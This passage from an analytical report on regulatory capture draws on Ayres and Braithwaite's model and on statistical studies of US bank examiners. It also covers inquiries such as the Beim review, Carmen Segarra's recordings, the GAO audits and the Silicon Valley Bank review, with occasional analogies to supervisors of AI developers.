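Officials may also be reluctant to contradict their own earlier advice. Suppose a supervisor's staff tell a developer in March that its plan for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons is adequate. In June they discover that the plan missed an obvious route to a weapon. To criticise the developer, they have to admit that they approved the plan. They may hesitate even if they want nothing from the developer, while successors who had no part in the approval might not. This could be tested in European drug regulation, where the same experts can advise a company on its trials and later judge the results.

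The game also treats influence as something the company gains by lobbying. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that people may come to identify with business without any lobbying, and that regulators often cooperate simply because conflict is unpleasant. Kwak's cultural capture works partly through this kind of identification. Officials under its influence may not feel tempted at all, because they no longer think leniency harms the public, and an investigator looking for the benefit *b* would find none.

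### When influence improves regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude that some capture is desirable. An agency that cares only about its own goals has a reason to harass companies that comply, and companies that expect harassment stop cooperating. An agency that gives some weight to the company's costs may leave a complying company alone. They distinguish three forms of capture by where the two sides start and where they end up.

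| Form of capture | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Both cooperate | Company evades, agency is lenient | Society loses |
| Zero-sum | Both are hostile | Company evades, agency is lenient | Company gains and the public loses |
| Efficient | Both are hostile | Both cooperate | Both gain |

Despite its name, zero-sum capture can raise or lower total welfare. The authors expect that it will often lower welfare, for instance when a community suffers more from pollution than the polluter saves.

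Sympathy for a company can stop officials from harassing it when it complies, but too much sympathy leads them to tolerate evasion. Let α be the weight that officials give to the company's payoff, with 1 − α for their own. In the worked example, harassing a complying company is worth 4(1 − α) to officials and leniency is worth 3, so they stop harassing it once α exceeds a quarter. Tolerating an evading company is worth 4α and strictness is worth 1, so they start tolerating evasion above a quarter too. In a single round, therefore, no level of sympathy prevents harassment without also encouraging tolerance of evasion. If mutual hostility were worth 2 to each side instead of 1, officials would not tolerate evasion until α reached a half, and any value between a quarter and a half would prevent both problems. In general, a safe range exists if officials lose more by tolerating evasion than they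 gain by harassing a company that complies. Ayres and Braithwaite hope to widen that range through training and a professional culture in which colleagues disapprove of both harassment and ignoring evasion.

The word "capture" is awkward here because scholars define it differently. Carpenter and Moss would not count influence as capture if the public gains from it. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, uses the word for an extremely close relationship between regulator and industry, and argues that capture and collaboration differ only in degree or in how people judge the results afterwards. On both views, closeness alone does not show whether the public has lost.

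Influence may also encourage companies to produce better information. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality* (2016), an industry can spend money to move an official's preferences towards its own, either by rent-seeking, which produces only influence, or by producing information that also reduces uncertainty about policy. The prospect of influence can lead the industry to produce more of this information. An AI developer might similarly pay for a careful study of its safeguards partly because it hopes the study will win over the supervisor. But a developer that can win officials over more cheaply with dinners and job offers has little reason to pay for the study.

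Reiss argues that companies give information more willingly to a friendly regulator. The main example is American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since 1975 run programmes that waive penalties for airlines and their staff when they report safety problems. One scholar estimated that the programmes have produced about 900,000 reports, and found a connection between the reports and the agency's later safety orders. Fatal accidents on commercial airlines have become far rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss accepts that many other things changed over that period and does not credit the programmes with the decline. The article contains no new data and calls for empirical work on when close relationships help and when they harm.

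One of Reiss's examples of harm also comes from the FAA. In 2007 it emerged that many Southwest Airlines planes had been flying in breach of a safety order, some with fatigue cracks. An inspector had apparently warned of the cracks as early as 2003, but the agency's principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers, and nothing happened. Agency staff also told Southwest about inspections in advance. Airlines in the reporting programmes got leniency too, but on terms that applied to every participant and normally excluded crimes and problems disclosed because an inspection was coming. In return, the agency learned about faults it would otherwise have missed. Southwest's leniency depended on a personal relationship and left a known fault unfixed.

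## What do statistical studies of bank examiners show?

The Southwest case came to light because something had gone wrong. Cases like it show that a close relationship can spoil supervision, but not how often it does. Banking offers a better chance of finding out, because American examiners have been giving thousands of banks numerical grades for decades.

Examiners normally visit a bank every 12 months, or every 18 if it is small. They read internal documents, review the loans and question the managers. They then grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on each of the six CAMELS components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. A 1 or 2 means few concerns, and a 3 or worse means moderate to extreme ones. The grade is confidential, but a bank with a bad one pays more for deposit insurance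 and may not get permission to merge or open branches. If examiners find a problem, they can ask the board for a written commitment to fix it, and can go on to issue formal orders, remove managers or end the bank's insurance. The grade combines facts with judgement, much as an AI supervisor's finding about a developer's safeguards would.

### Two supervisors at the same bank

Comparing the grades given by a strict agency with those given by a lenient one proves little, because American banks partly choose their supervisor by taking a charter, or licence, from either the federal government or a state. If banks that plan to take more risks prefer the agency they expect to be more lenient, the two agencies' grades will differ partly because their banks differ.

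*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) separates the effect of the examiner from the condition of the bank. The Riegle Act of 1994 aimed to cut paperwork for state-chartered banks by letting state and federal examiners take turns. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The turn changes every 12 or 18 months regardless of the bank's condition, so a bank has no reason to be weaker in federal years than in state years. If the same banks get worse grades from federal examiners, the examiners must be the cause.

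The authors used confidential records of about 45,000 examinations at 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. In simplified form, they estimated

grade = bank's usual grade + effect of that quarter + β × F + chance

where F is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if a state agency did. They found that β was 0.095. That is as if one bank in ten got a grade one step worse because it happened to be the federal examiners' turn. The gap was widest for management (0.119), which leaves the most to the examiner's judgement.

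One study reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, but its counts of 3,665 federal and 2,281 state downgrades give a ratio of 1.6. For downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse, the ratio was 2.2. State examiners also made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so a bank's grade tended to worsen at a federal visit and partly recover at the next state one. Some banks adjusted their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

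The Conference of State Bank Supervisors disputed the study's design in a letter about the paper's first version (CSBS 2012). It wrote that state and federal agencies share their conclusions whichever one leads an examination, that staff from both often take part, and that regulators can change a grade between visits. The paper reports that its results stayed the same without the larger banks that state and federal agencies examine jointly. Coordination should also bring state and federal grades closer together, so the gap might exceed 0.095 if examiners worked entirely alone.

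CSBS also objected that a harsher grade is not necessarily a more accurate one. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by looking at what happened to the banks. The gap between federal and state grades was wider in states where more banks failed, and where the FDIC sold the assets of troubled banks at deeper discounts. The gap also helped predict which individual banks would get into trouble. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 per cent more likely to fall to a 4 or 5 later, even allowing for its average past grade. The researchers accept that this does not prove that state leniency caused the trouble. They found no sign that federal strictness slowed the growth of lending.

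The start of the rotation provides a separate test, because state and federal supervisors had previously both overseen each bank in every cycle. Once they began taking turns, the grades of state-chartered banks improved by 0.081 compared with those of similar national and savings banks, whose supervision had not changed. The authors infer that supervision became softer once the stricter examiners came only every other time.

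The alternation reveals only differences between supervisors, so β would be zero if bankers had captured state and federal examiners equally. The banks in the study were also small, with average assets in 1996 of $95 million for those alternating with the FDIC and $160 million for those alternating with the Federal Reserve. They stayed in the rotation only while they were rated 1 or 2, so the study reveals little about how examiners treat a giant company or one already in trouble.

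State supervisors thought the worst leniency was that of federal supervisors toward the largest banks. CSBS cited the minutes of an FDIC board meeting in November 2008, when the government was deciding whether to rescue Citigroup. The bank's liquidity grade was still a 3, although its federal supervisor was close to having to shut its national banks because they could not meet demands for cash. When asked why, the head of that agency replied that the grade was essentially based on the bank's expected position after the rescue. The state supervisors had their own reputation to defend, but the rotation study could not have picked up this case.

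### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state examiners were protecting the local economy, lacked the skill or money to do the job, or were corrupt or captured.

When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state grades was about 50 per cent wider. House price growth one standard deviation lower widened it by about 20 per cent. State examiners were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. A bad grade can hasten a bank's closure or its sale to a company from another state, which may mean fewer local jobs and loans. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, this leniency is capture only if the banks brought it about. CSBS defended some of the difference as local knowledge, arguing that it would have been wrong to treat regions in very different circumstances alike.

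Skill mattered somewhat less, though the gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and in states whose examiners were more experienced. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget made no clear difference, so a supervisor may gain more from better staff than from more staff.

To test whether corruption explained the gap, the authors compared it with each state's record of convicting officials, a ranking of its anti-corruption laws and a score for the quality of its institutions. None of these had a clear relationship with leniency. States that spent more per head had softer examiners, and the effect was about as large as that of unemployment. The authors included spending because poor fiscal policy can go with corruption, but they think this result is hard to read as evidence of corruption. They conclude that there is "no support for the corruption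 hypothesis".

That conclusion is stronger than the tests allow, because convictions of officials across a state's government reveal little about whether bankers influence the bank examiners. A year earlier, the abstract of the 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* had instead listed capture by the industry among the explanations for differences between states. State supervisors had called that claim insulting and unsubstantiated.

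Fees paid to the agency, rather than to its staff, may also make examiners more lenient. State agencies charge banks a fee that rises with their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge banks for examinations. If fees lead to leniency, state examiners should be most lenient with their largest banks, and they were. For a bank one standard deviation larger than average, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 30 per cent wider. However, a large bank also employs more local people, is harder to understand, and can more easily switch to another supervisor. The study had no data on what each bank paid, and some states may put the fees into general funds. The result is consistent with an effect of fees but cannot separate it from these other explanations.

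Banks may also seek out lenient supervisors. More new banks opened in or moved to states where local examiners were lenient compared with federal ones. An agency that wants to keep its banks has a reason to stay lenient, even if no banker asks it to.

### Does the prospect of a bank job soften examiners?

Critics of the revolving door suspect that examiners go easy on banks in return for later jobs, an idea economists call the quid-pro-quo hypothesis. The rival "regulatory schooling" hypothesis is that supervisors learn complicated rules at work and banks pay for that knowledge. If that is right, examiners gain nothing by going easy on banks and may gain from a reputation for rigour.

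Agarwal and colleagues used state examiners' online CVs to work out what share of each state's examiners later found jobs in finance. States with a higher share were stricter, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the hope of such jobs made examiners lenient. The gap between state and federal grades was about a quarter narrower for each standard deviation increase in the share. Their explanation is that good examiners are harder to fool and also more likely to be hired. But the study compares whole states, so it could miss an examiner who went easy on the one bank that later hired them, since this would hardly change the state's average.

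Three of the same authors, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, again used online CVs to follow the careers of 34,064 people who had worked for a federal or state banking regulator. They also counted the most severe public orders that each federal agency had issued in each state and year. If banks reward leniency, fewer regulators should move to the private sector when enforcement is heavy. Instead, slightly more did, and many more people moved into regulation. One would expect both increases if people join regulators to learn new rules and leave to sell what they know.

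The authors call this evidence "admittedly naïve" as a test of either hypothesis. The sample covers everyone who listed a regulator as an employer, so it includes many people who never examined a bank. A banking crisis also brings more orders and more hiring, although the pattern held when the authors compared states within the same year. "Schooling" can also distort regulation, because staff who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules may prefer complicated ones.

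Lucca and colleagues found a different problem with the revolving door, the loss of staff. The median stay was six years, but people with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others. About 88 per cent of those who joined in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. Because experienced examiners are stricter, these losses may make an agency more lenient, as the departure of tougher inspectors could in the nursing-home study.

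In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied senior executives of American financial firms between 2001 and 2015. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites their finding that 31 per cent of 994 listed financial firms had at least one former regulator on the board or in upper management. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry. Investors evidently valued these hires, and Shive and Forster found that firms paid the former regulators a premium.

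A higher share price fits both hypotheses, but the firms' later behaviour helps distinguish between them. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific movement in the share price fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average. The firms also borrowed less relative to their assets, and some cut their dividends. The effect was strongest when the new hire came from an agency that monitors banks' financial risk, and it did not appear when the agency did not oversee the firm. A firm that made the hire to get gentler treatment would have little reason to become more cautious, so the results favour expertise. However, some firms may have made the hire because their supervisor was already pressing them to reduce risk.

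Shive and Forster found little sign of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a financial firm hired a former regulator. They could see only public penalties, so they conclude only that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant". Bank examiners do much of their work through private commitments and conversations, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

A more precise test would compare how an official treated a future employer with how the same official treated everyone else. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* describes research on more than 10,000 American patent examiners that comes closer to this test. Examiners who left to work in patent practice had granted 10 to 16 per cent more patents to the companies that later employed them. The article reports a similar pattern at credit rating agencies, private companies that grade debt. Patent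 examiners decide thousands of separate applications, so a researcher can match each decision to a later job. None of the bank studies matches decisions to jobs in this way.

| Where to look | If firms reward favours | If firms buy expertise | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the private sector when enforcement is heavy | Fewer | More | Slightly more (Lucca and colleagues) |
| The firm's risk after the hire | No reason to fall | Falls | Fell (Shive and Forster) |
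| Penalties around the time of the hire | Fewer | About the same | Little change in public ones (Shive and Forster) |
| How officials treated their later employer | More gently than others | Much like others | More gently, among patent examiners (Chicago Booth) |

More recent work also supports the expertise explanation. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) suggests that senior regulators build "bureaucratic capital" through active enforcement, which signals their competence to future employers. Both motives can operate in the same agency. A senior official may build a reputation by being tough in public, while a junior colleague spares one particular firm.

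### What examiners learn by being close

The evidence suggests that keeping examiners at a distance from banks weakens oversight, even if closeness also softens them. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied closures of supervisory offices, which forced examiners to work from farther away. They found that oversight weakened and banks became riskier, according to *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). Because a closure changes the distance without the bank moving, the result is less likely to reflect a bank's choice of location. But closures may also drive away experienced staff who do not want to relocate, in which case distance would be only part of the cause.

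Beyhaghi and colleagues asked whether examiners learn anything that is not already evident from accounts and markets. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve alone supervises these companies, so differences between agencies could not affect the results. It rates them on a similar scale from 1 to 5.

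The study first predicted each grade from the company's previous grade and its accounts, adding share-price data for listed companies. It then rounded the prediction to a whole number and subtracted it from the grade the examiner gave. If the model predicted 2.3 and the examiner gave a 3, the deviation was 3 − 2 = 1, one step tougher than expected. Finally, the study looked at when examiners' grades differed most from the predictions.

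The model explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in grades, so examiners mostly follow the figures and the previous examiner's grade. On average, grades differed from the model's prediction by 0.219 of a grade in either direction. This difference was about 15 per cent smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the company than when it was within 25 miles, and about 12 per cent smaller when the examiner worked off-site. It was also about 20 per cent smaller for listed companies, about which the public knows more, than for unlisted ones. The effect of distance persisted when the analysis covered only cases in which a company got a new examiner. The paper concludes that examiners pick up information in person that the accounts do not contain.

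This design could mistake capture for good information. The study ignores the sign of the deviation here because the researchers could not know whether an examiner had learned good news or bad. An examiner who lives near a bank and likes its managers might also deviate from the figures, always in the bank's favour, and would count as well informed. Researchers could separate favouritism from information by testing whether the deviations of nearby examiners predict later trouble better than those of distant ones.

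The companies' later results help somewhat in judging whether the unexpected grades were justified. After a grade one step tougher than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9 per cent lower and its capital ratios 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. Companies that got unexpectedly lenient grades later had more bad loans, by about 0.1 percentage points against an average of 1.3 per cent. If examiners had been lenient because of good news that the accounts missed, those companies should not have done worse. Either the examiners were mistaken or the companies treated the good grade as permission to take more risk.

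This is also the best evidence here that strict supervision changes how companies behave. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite other studies in which inspections led banks to take less risk and lend less to weak borrowers, and one that found that supervisors use private information to anticipate bank failures. Tougher supervision also has a downside, since lending in their own study fell by 2.1 percentage points after an unexpectedly harsh grade. Agarwal and his co-authors found no such effect on loan growth, but they compared two kinds of agency rather than individual unexpected grades.

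Some bank examiners also seem to be consistently tougher than others. If an examiner had graded other companies one step more harshly than predicted, on average, the next company could expect a grade about a quarter of a step harsher. The examiner's toughness accounts for only a modest part of a grade. The nursing-home study, by contrast, concluded that inspectors' attitudes explained little about how tough they were. An examiner who is lenient with every bank may simply be lenient by temperament, so leniency towards one bank in particular is stronger evidence of capture.

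Leniency also changed over time across the whole system. Grades were 0.28 of a step more lenient than predicted at the worst point of the 2007–2009 crisis, 0.08 tougher in 2014, after Congress tightened the rules, and lenient again before several banks failed in 2023. Some of this may be a flaw in the method, since a single model has to fit both calm and crisis years. But a swing that affects examiners across the country at once is more likely to come from politics or a shared mood than from friendships between individual examiners and bankers.

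### Which mechanisms the numbers support

Concern for the local economy is the best-supported cause of leniency. Leniency varies with both unemployment and house prices, and the rotation of supervisors rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that weak banks choose soft supervisors. The evidence that training and experience make examiners stricter is weaker but consistent. Both effects can occur without bankers doing anything to influence examiners.

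The evidence on material capture is thinner. The studies of bank regulators do not support the claim that the prospect of a job makes regulators lenient in general. However, these studies could easily miss favours to a particular employer, which the patent study did find. Fees remain a plausible influence, but these data cannot isolate their effect.

None of these studies directly tests for cultural capture. A grade influenced by identity, status or relationships, the channels Kwak describes, looks the same as one that reflects an honest difference of opinion. The office closures are evidence against the idea that examiners' nearness to banks does more harm than good on average, but a single bank that had won over its examiner would not show up in an average.

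These researchers also did not observe bankers trying to influence an examiner, which Carpenter and Moss require before they will classify leniency as capture. The rotation design could be used on AI models if two supervisors judged the same model, but it too would measure only a difference in strictness. To learn why one supervisor was more lenient, an investigator needs the examiners' notes and their own accounts of what happened, like those obtained by reviewers at the New York Fed and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office.

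## What did official inquiries into bank supervisors find?

Since the 2007–2009 crisis, official investigators have interviewed American bank examiners and read their case files, and journalists have obtained one examiner's secret recordings.

### The 2009 review of the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, supervises many of Wall Street's largest banks for the Federal Reserve. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim to work out what it should learn from the financial crisis. Beim taught at Columbia Business School and had spent more than 20 years in investment banking. He worked with eight senior New York Fed officers over the summer, and the inquiry interviewed dozens of employees. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, Beim could ask anyone any question, as long as the results stayed secret.

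The review described an institution that deferred to the banks, and officers who deferred to their superiors as if in an army. Managers wanted consensus before acting, and each round of vetting tended to make a finding milder. Examiners kept quiet for fear of making a mistake or contradicting their bosses. Specialists in particular risks complained that the "relationship managers" stationed at each bank controlled access to it and were too deferential to its executives. Before the crisis, staff gave long presentations on the risks building up in the financial system, but Beim told ProPublica that nobody ended those meetings by proposing what to do.

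One supervisor told the inquiry, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to take the remark out of a footnote, and he refused. The report became public only in 2011, when the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis released it with hundreds of other documents.

Beim told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014) that the review had found no evidence of the New York Fed putting banks' interests ahead of the public's, but had found a great deal of what he called the weak form of capture, in which a regulator does not strictly enforce rules that companies dislike. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's "weak capture", Beim's term covers timid enforcement whatever its cause.

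Beim thought some of the timidity came from inside the institution, because agreeing with the boss is a good way to get promoted. He also believed that bright mid-career regulators all have some hope of a well-paid job at a bank. His example was Michael Silva, one of the eight officers, who later led the team supervising Goldman Sachs and left for GE Capital in 2013. This is only a suspicion about Silva's motives, and the studies of examiners' careers do not show that such hopes generally make regulators lenient.

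Beim's other explanation was that examiners need bankers to explain things. In 1979, when he was at Bankers Trust, he became interested in swaps, a new kind of financial contract. About a year later, the New York Fed asked to bring a team over to learn about them. He spent several hours explaining, but the officials still understood swaps far less well than the bankers who traded them. Beim argued that a bank will give a confrontational examiner data but will not explain what the data mean.

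The promise of secrecy gave employees a reason to be frank with Beim. They were also speaking just after a disaster, when past deference was easy to see. Interviews like these can show that staff felt pressure to be mild, but not how many findings changed as a result or whether the banks had done anything to create the pressure.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would challenge the consensus. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks comply with rules, and assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs, which Silva led. Segarra worried about what she saw and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. Silva fired her after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made the recordings public in September 2014.

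Many of them concern a deal that Goldman reported to its supervisors in January 2012. The Spanish bank Santander was under pressure to hold more capital. Goldman agreed to take some of the shares that Santander owned in its Brazilian subsidiary and return them after a few years, which helped Santander meet its capital target early. Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million and called the deal "legal but shady". The New York Fed's general counsel told him not to claim powers that the New York Fed did not have.

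Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was for the firm's own benefit, and the supervisors moved on. Afterwards, one examiner worried that they might "discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things in the future". The law already required Goldman to answer the New York Fed's questions, so even a supervisor with legal powers can hold back to keep a company volunteering information.

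Segarra examined whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. After nearly seven months and at least 15 meetings, she concluded it did not. She and another examiner said specialists from the teams at other banks had agreed with her. Then a colleague pointed out a section on conflicts in Goldman's published code of conduct. In a 40-minute meeting, Silva and his deputy pressed her to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and needed to improve it. She refused, but said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her conclusion. Silva fired her a week later for substituting her own judgement for everyone else's.

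The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, and it rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman called her claim about its policy "just plain wrong" and said she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. She sued the New York Fed, and a judge dismissed the case without ruling on its merits because the facts did not fit the statute she relied on.

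Each side has some support. Two experts with experience as bank examiners read Goldman's code of conduct for ProPublica and said it would not meet the Federal Reserve's guidance. A Goldman executive had also told supervisors there was "no one policy per se". But Segarra sometimes interrupted people in the recordings, and her manager had warned her about her manner months before the final dispute.

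The recordings are good evidence that managers pressed an examiner to soften a finding, and the softer version suited the bank. But ProPublica describes no request from Goldman to change it, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Caution about legal powers and a habit of consensus could also explain what happened in the meeting. The recordings cover only one team, and the person who made them later became a party to a lawsuit.

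### Three audits by the Government Accountability Office

In April 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) began auditing how three federal bank supervisors guard against capture, at the request of two members of Congress, Maxine Waters and Al Green. The audits took until 2020 to finish:

- GAO's *Improved Implementation of Federal Reserve Policies Could Help Mitigate Threats to Independence* (2017) deals with the Federal Reserve's programme for the largest institutions, of which there were 13.
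- GAO's *OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* (2019) deals with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.
- GAO's *FDIC Could Better Address Regulatory Capture Risks* (2020) deals with the deposit insurer, which supervised about 3,300 mostly smaller institutions.

GAO defined capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, but in the Federal Reserve audit it also used the broader phrase "threats to independence" to include leniency that industry had not caused. It then asked whether each agency had controls that would make capture difficult. Some controls, such as extra layers of review, rotation, and written records of dissent, make any one examiner less worth capturing. Others limit what a bank can offer, for example by banning examiners from owning its shares. GAO also looked at whether training, promotion and leadership encouraged independence.

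| Agency | What GAO examined | Main weaknesses | Recommendations and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Policies, interviews, focus groups, and staff disclosures from 2011 to 2016 | Unfinished system for managing risks such as capture; weak monitoring of some policies; no systematic data on staff moves to and from industry | Six; neither agreed nor disagreed |
| OCC | Files from three examinations; interviews with 69 staff | No duty to record the deliberations and contacts with banks behind major decisions; a rule that staff delete drafts; no check for conflicts of interest when staffing a team | Nine; agreed with one, disagreed with five, took no position on three |
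| FDIC | Files on ten banks; interviews with 44 staff | Some managers did not clearly record how they decided that banks had fixed problems; no process for learning where departing examiners went | Four; neither agreed nor disagreed, but planned steps that would meet two |

The OCC required staff to delete drafts of key documents and did not require them to keep notes of contacts with banks, so its records might not show whether a change was an honest correction or a favour to a bank. It also judged its risk of capture by only two factors, the tone of its media coverage and how often examiners moved between banks, so it could score well even if its examiners had become too friendly with bankers.

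As a control on the revolving door, the FDIC had to review the work papers of any examiner-in-charge, the person who leads an examination, who accepted a job with a bank they had examined in the previous 18 months. Work papers are the notes and evidence behind an examination, so a reviewer could check whether the evidence supported the conclusions and whether the examiner had passed over a problem. Such a review could reveal favours to a particular employer that studies of whole agencies could miss. But the FDIC did not collect information on where departing employees were going, so it could not reliably tell when to start a review.

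Even with that information, the rule would leave gaps. It covers jobs at the banks themselves, but GAO noted that law firms, consultancies and accountants may offer jobs on behalf of their bank clients. A reviewer also cannot assess a problem that the examiner saw but never wrote down.

The FDIC replied that a four-year review had found no evidence of capture. GAO had mainly checked whether controls existed and whether staff followed them, and had looked at the files of only ten banks. If capture had distorted one examination in twenty, an auditor who could recognise every distorted file would still find none in a random sample of ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). GAO did not choose its files at random, and warned that they did not represent the FDIC's work as a whole.

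The weaknesses GAO found are not evidence of capture, because a manager who fails to record why a bank's problem counts as fixed may simply be busy. But if nobody has checked for capture, GAO cannot rule it out.

### Silicon Valley Bank

On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and California's regulator closed it the next day. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work within weeks. *Key Takeaways*, a summary of that review, puts much of the blame on the bank's managers and directors, but also describes supervisors who saw problems and acted slowly.

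The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to more than $211 billion. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it handled the risk of rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They planned to lower the related rating, but the bank failed before they did. They rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 while repeatedly noting that it managed risk poorly.

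A critic could easily read this as capture, with friendly examiners giving good grades to a bank they knew to be weak. The Federal Reserve's review offers several other explanations:

- **Policy.** After Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the Federal Reserve Board raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. This delayed stricter treatment of the bank by at least three years. Senior officials also worried that supervisors would apply large-bank standards too early.
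- **Burden of proof.** Staff said they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a formal agreement on its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.
- **Resources.** Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent.
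- **Hand-over.** A new team took over in 2021 without a defined plan for the transition. It inherited the view that the bank was well managed, which made a downgrade harder.

Caution and consensus slowed supervision in San Francisco more than a decade after Beim described them in New York. The documents suggest that the San Francisco staff were responding to signals from Washington, and the review does not attribute the delays to favours from the bank. Capture could still have happened in Congress or at the Board, but examiners' files could not show whether it did.

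The Federal Reserve's internal checks did not catch the problem. In 2022, Board staff assessing the San Francisco office credited the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank with "superior ability" and rated the office's supervision of large banks "Strong", the highest grade.

In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued instead that supervisors had become distracted from financial safety and behaved more like management consultants. The bank's 31 open findings partly support this, since about half concerned information technology, data or outside suppliers and only one concerned interest rates. However, six concerned whether the bank could meet withdrawals. Examiners had issued those six in November 2021, sixteen months before the run, but did not make the bank fix the problem in time.

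### What the agencies changed, and whether it worked

Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, told the same Senate hearing as Beim that many of the New York Fed's changes directly reflected the 2009 review. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve now made the most important decisions about the largest institutions, and only three of its 16 members came from the New York Fed. Supervisors made more use of horizontal reviews, which examine one issue across several banks at once. The New York Fed still moved examiners to another institution after three to five years, and now also made them spend more time at headquarters and assessed them on their willingness to share their views.

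Some of these changes overlapped with Segarra's time there, yet her managers still treated her outspokenness as a fault. Examiners who spend more time at headquarters may also learn less, since the bank studies suggest that they learn more when they are close to a bank.

The closest thing to a measurement of the reforms is a staff survey in *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016), an evaluation by the Federal Reserve's inspector general that the agency itself requested. The inspector general sent the survey to 1,029 people who supervised large institutions at ten regional Reserve Banks, and 737 completed it. Asked whether it was safe to speak up, 71.8 per cent answered favourably. Answers were less favourable on sharing views with managers and senior decision-makers, and results varied widely between Reserve Banks and between teams.

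Interviews with more than 240 employees helped explain why staff stayed silent. Managers did not ask for views often enough, and staff had poor relationships with the people who made the final decisions. Some feared retaliation in their performance reviews or thought that nothing would happen if they spoke up. Others believed they had to be completely certain before speaking up. The Federal Reserve OIG also found no formal opportunity for examiners to tell decision-makers about a disagreement. The head of the Board's supervision division accepted all 11 recommendations, including one to create such an opportunity.

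This was a single survey with no comparable results from before the reforms, so it cannot show whether they helped. It also measured examiners' willingness to speak up, and an agency whose examiners speak up could still be lenient. None of these inquiries tested whether banks got tougher or more accurate ratings after an agency introduced rotation, shared decisions or horizontal reviews. GAO's recommendations concerned whether agencies had sound controls, so an agency could adopt them all without anyone learning whether they reduced capture.

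### The new direction since 2025

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve sent its supervisors a new set of operating principles, reflecting the priorities of Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced them with a fuller version in April 2026. Under it, examiners should concentrate on risks that could do material financial harm to a bank and spend less time on procedures and documentation.

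Examiners can issue a finding on safety and soundness only if a problem has significantly harmed the bank's finances or has a significant probability of doing so. An enforcement action based on an unsafe practice requires both the probability and the harm to be "abnormal", which the memo defines as substantially higher than significant. If a bank identifies a problem itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners should normally make a non-binding observation instead of a finding. They should also usually rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that a problem is fixed, unless they have judged those auditors ineffective.

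The Federal Reserve's supervisory operating principles favour the banks on balance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that industry groups praised the 2025 version and Bowman's predecessor criticised it. The OCC and the FDIC had proposed narrowing their own findings in a similar way in October 2025, according to another law firm, Simpson Thacher (2025).

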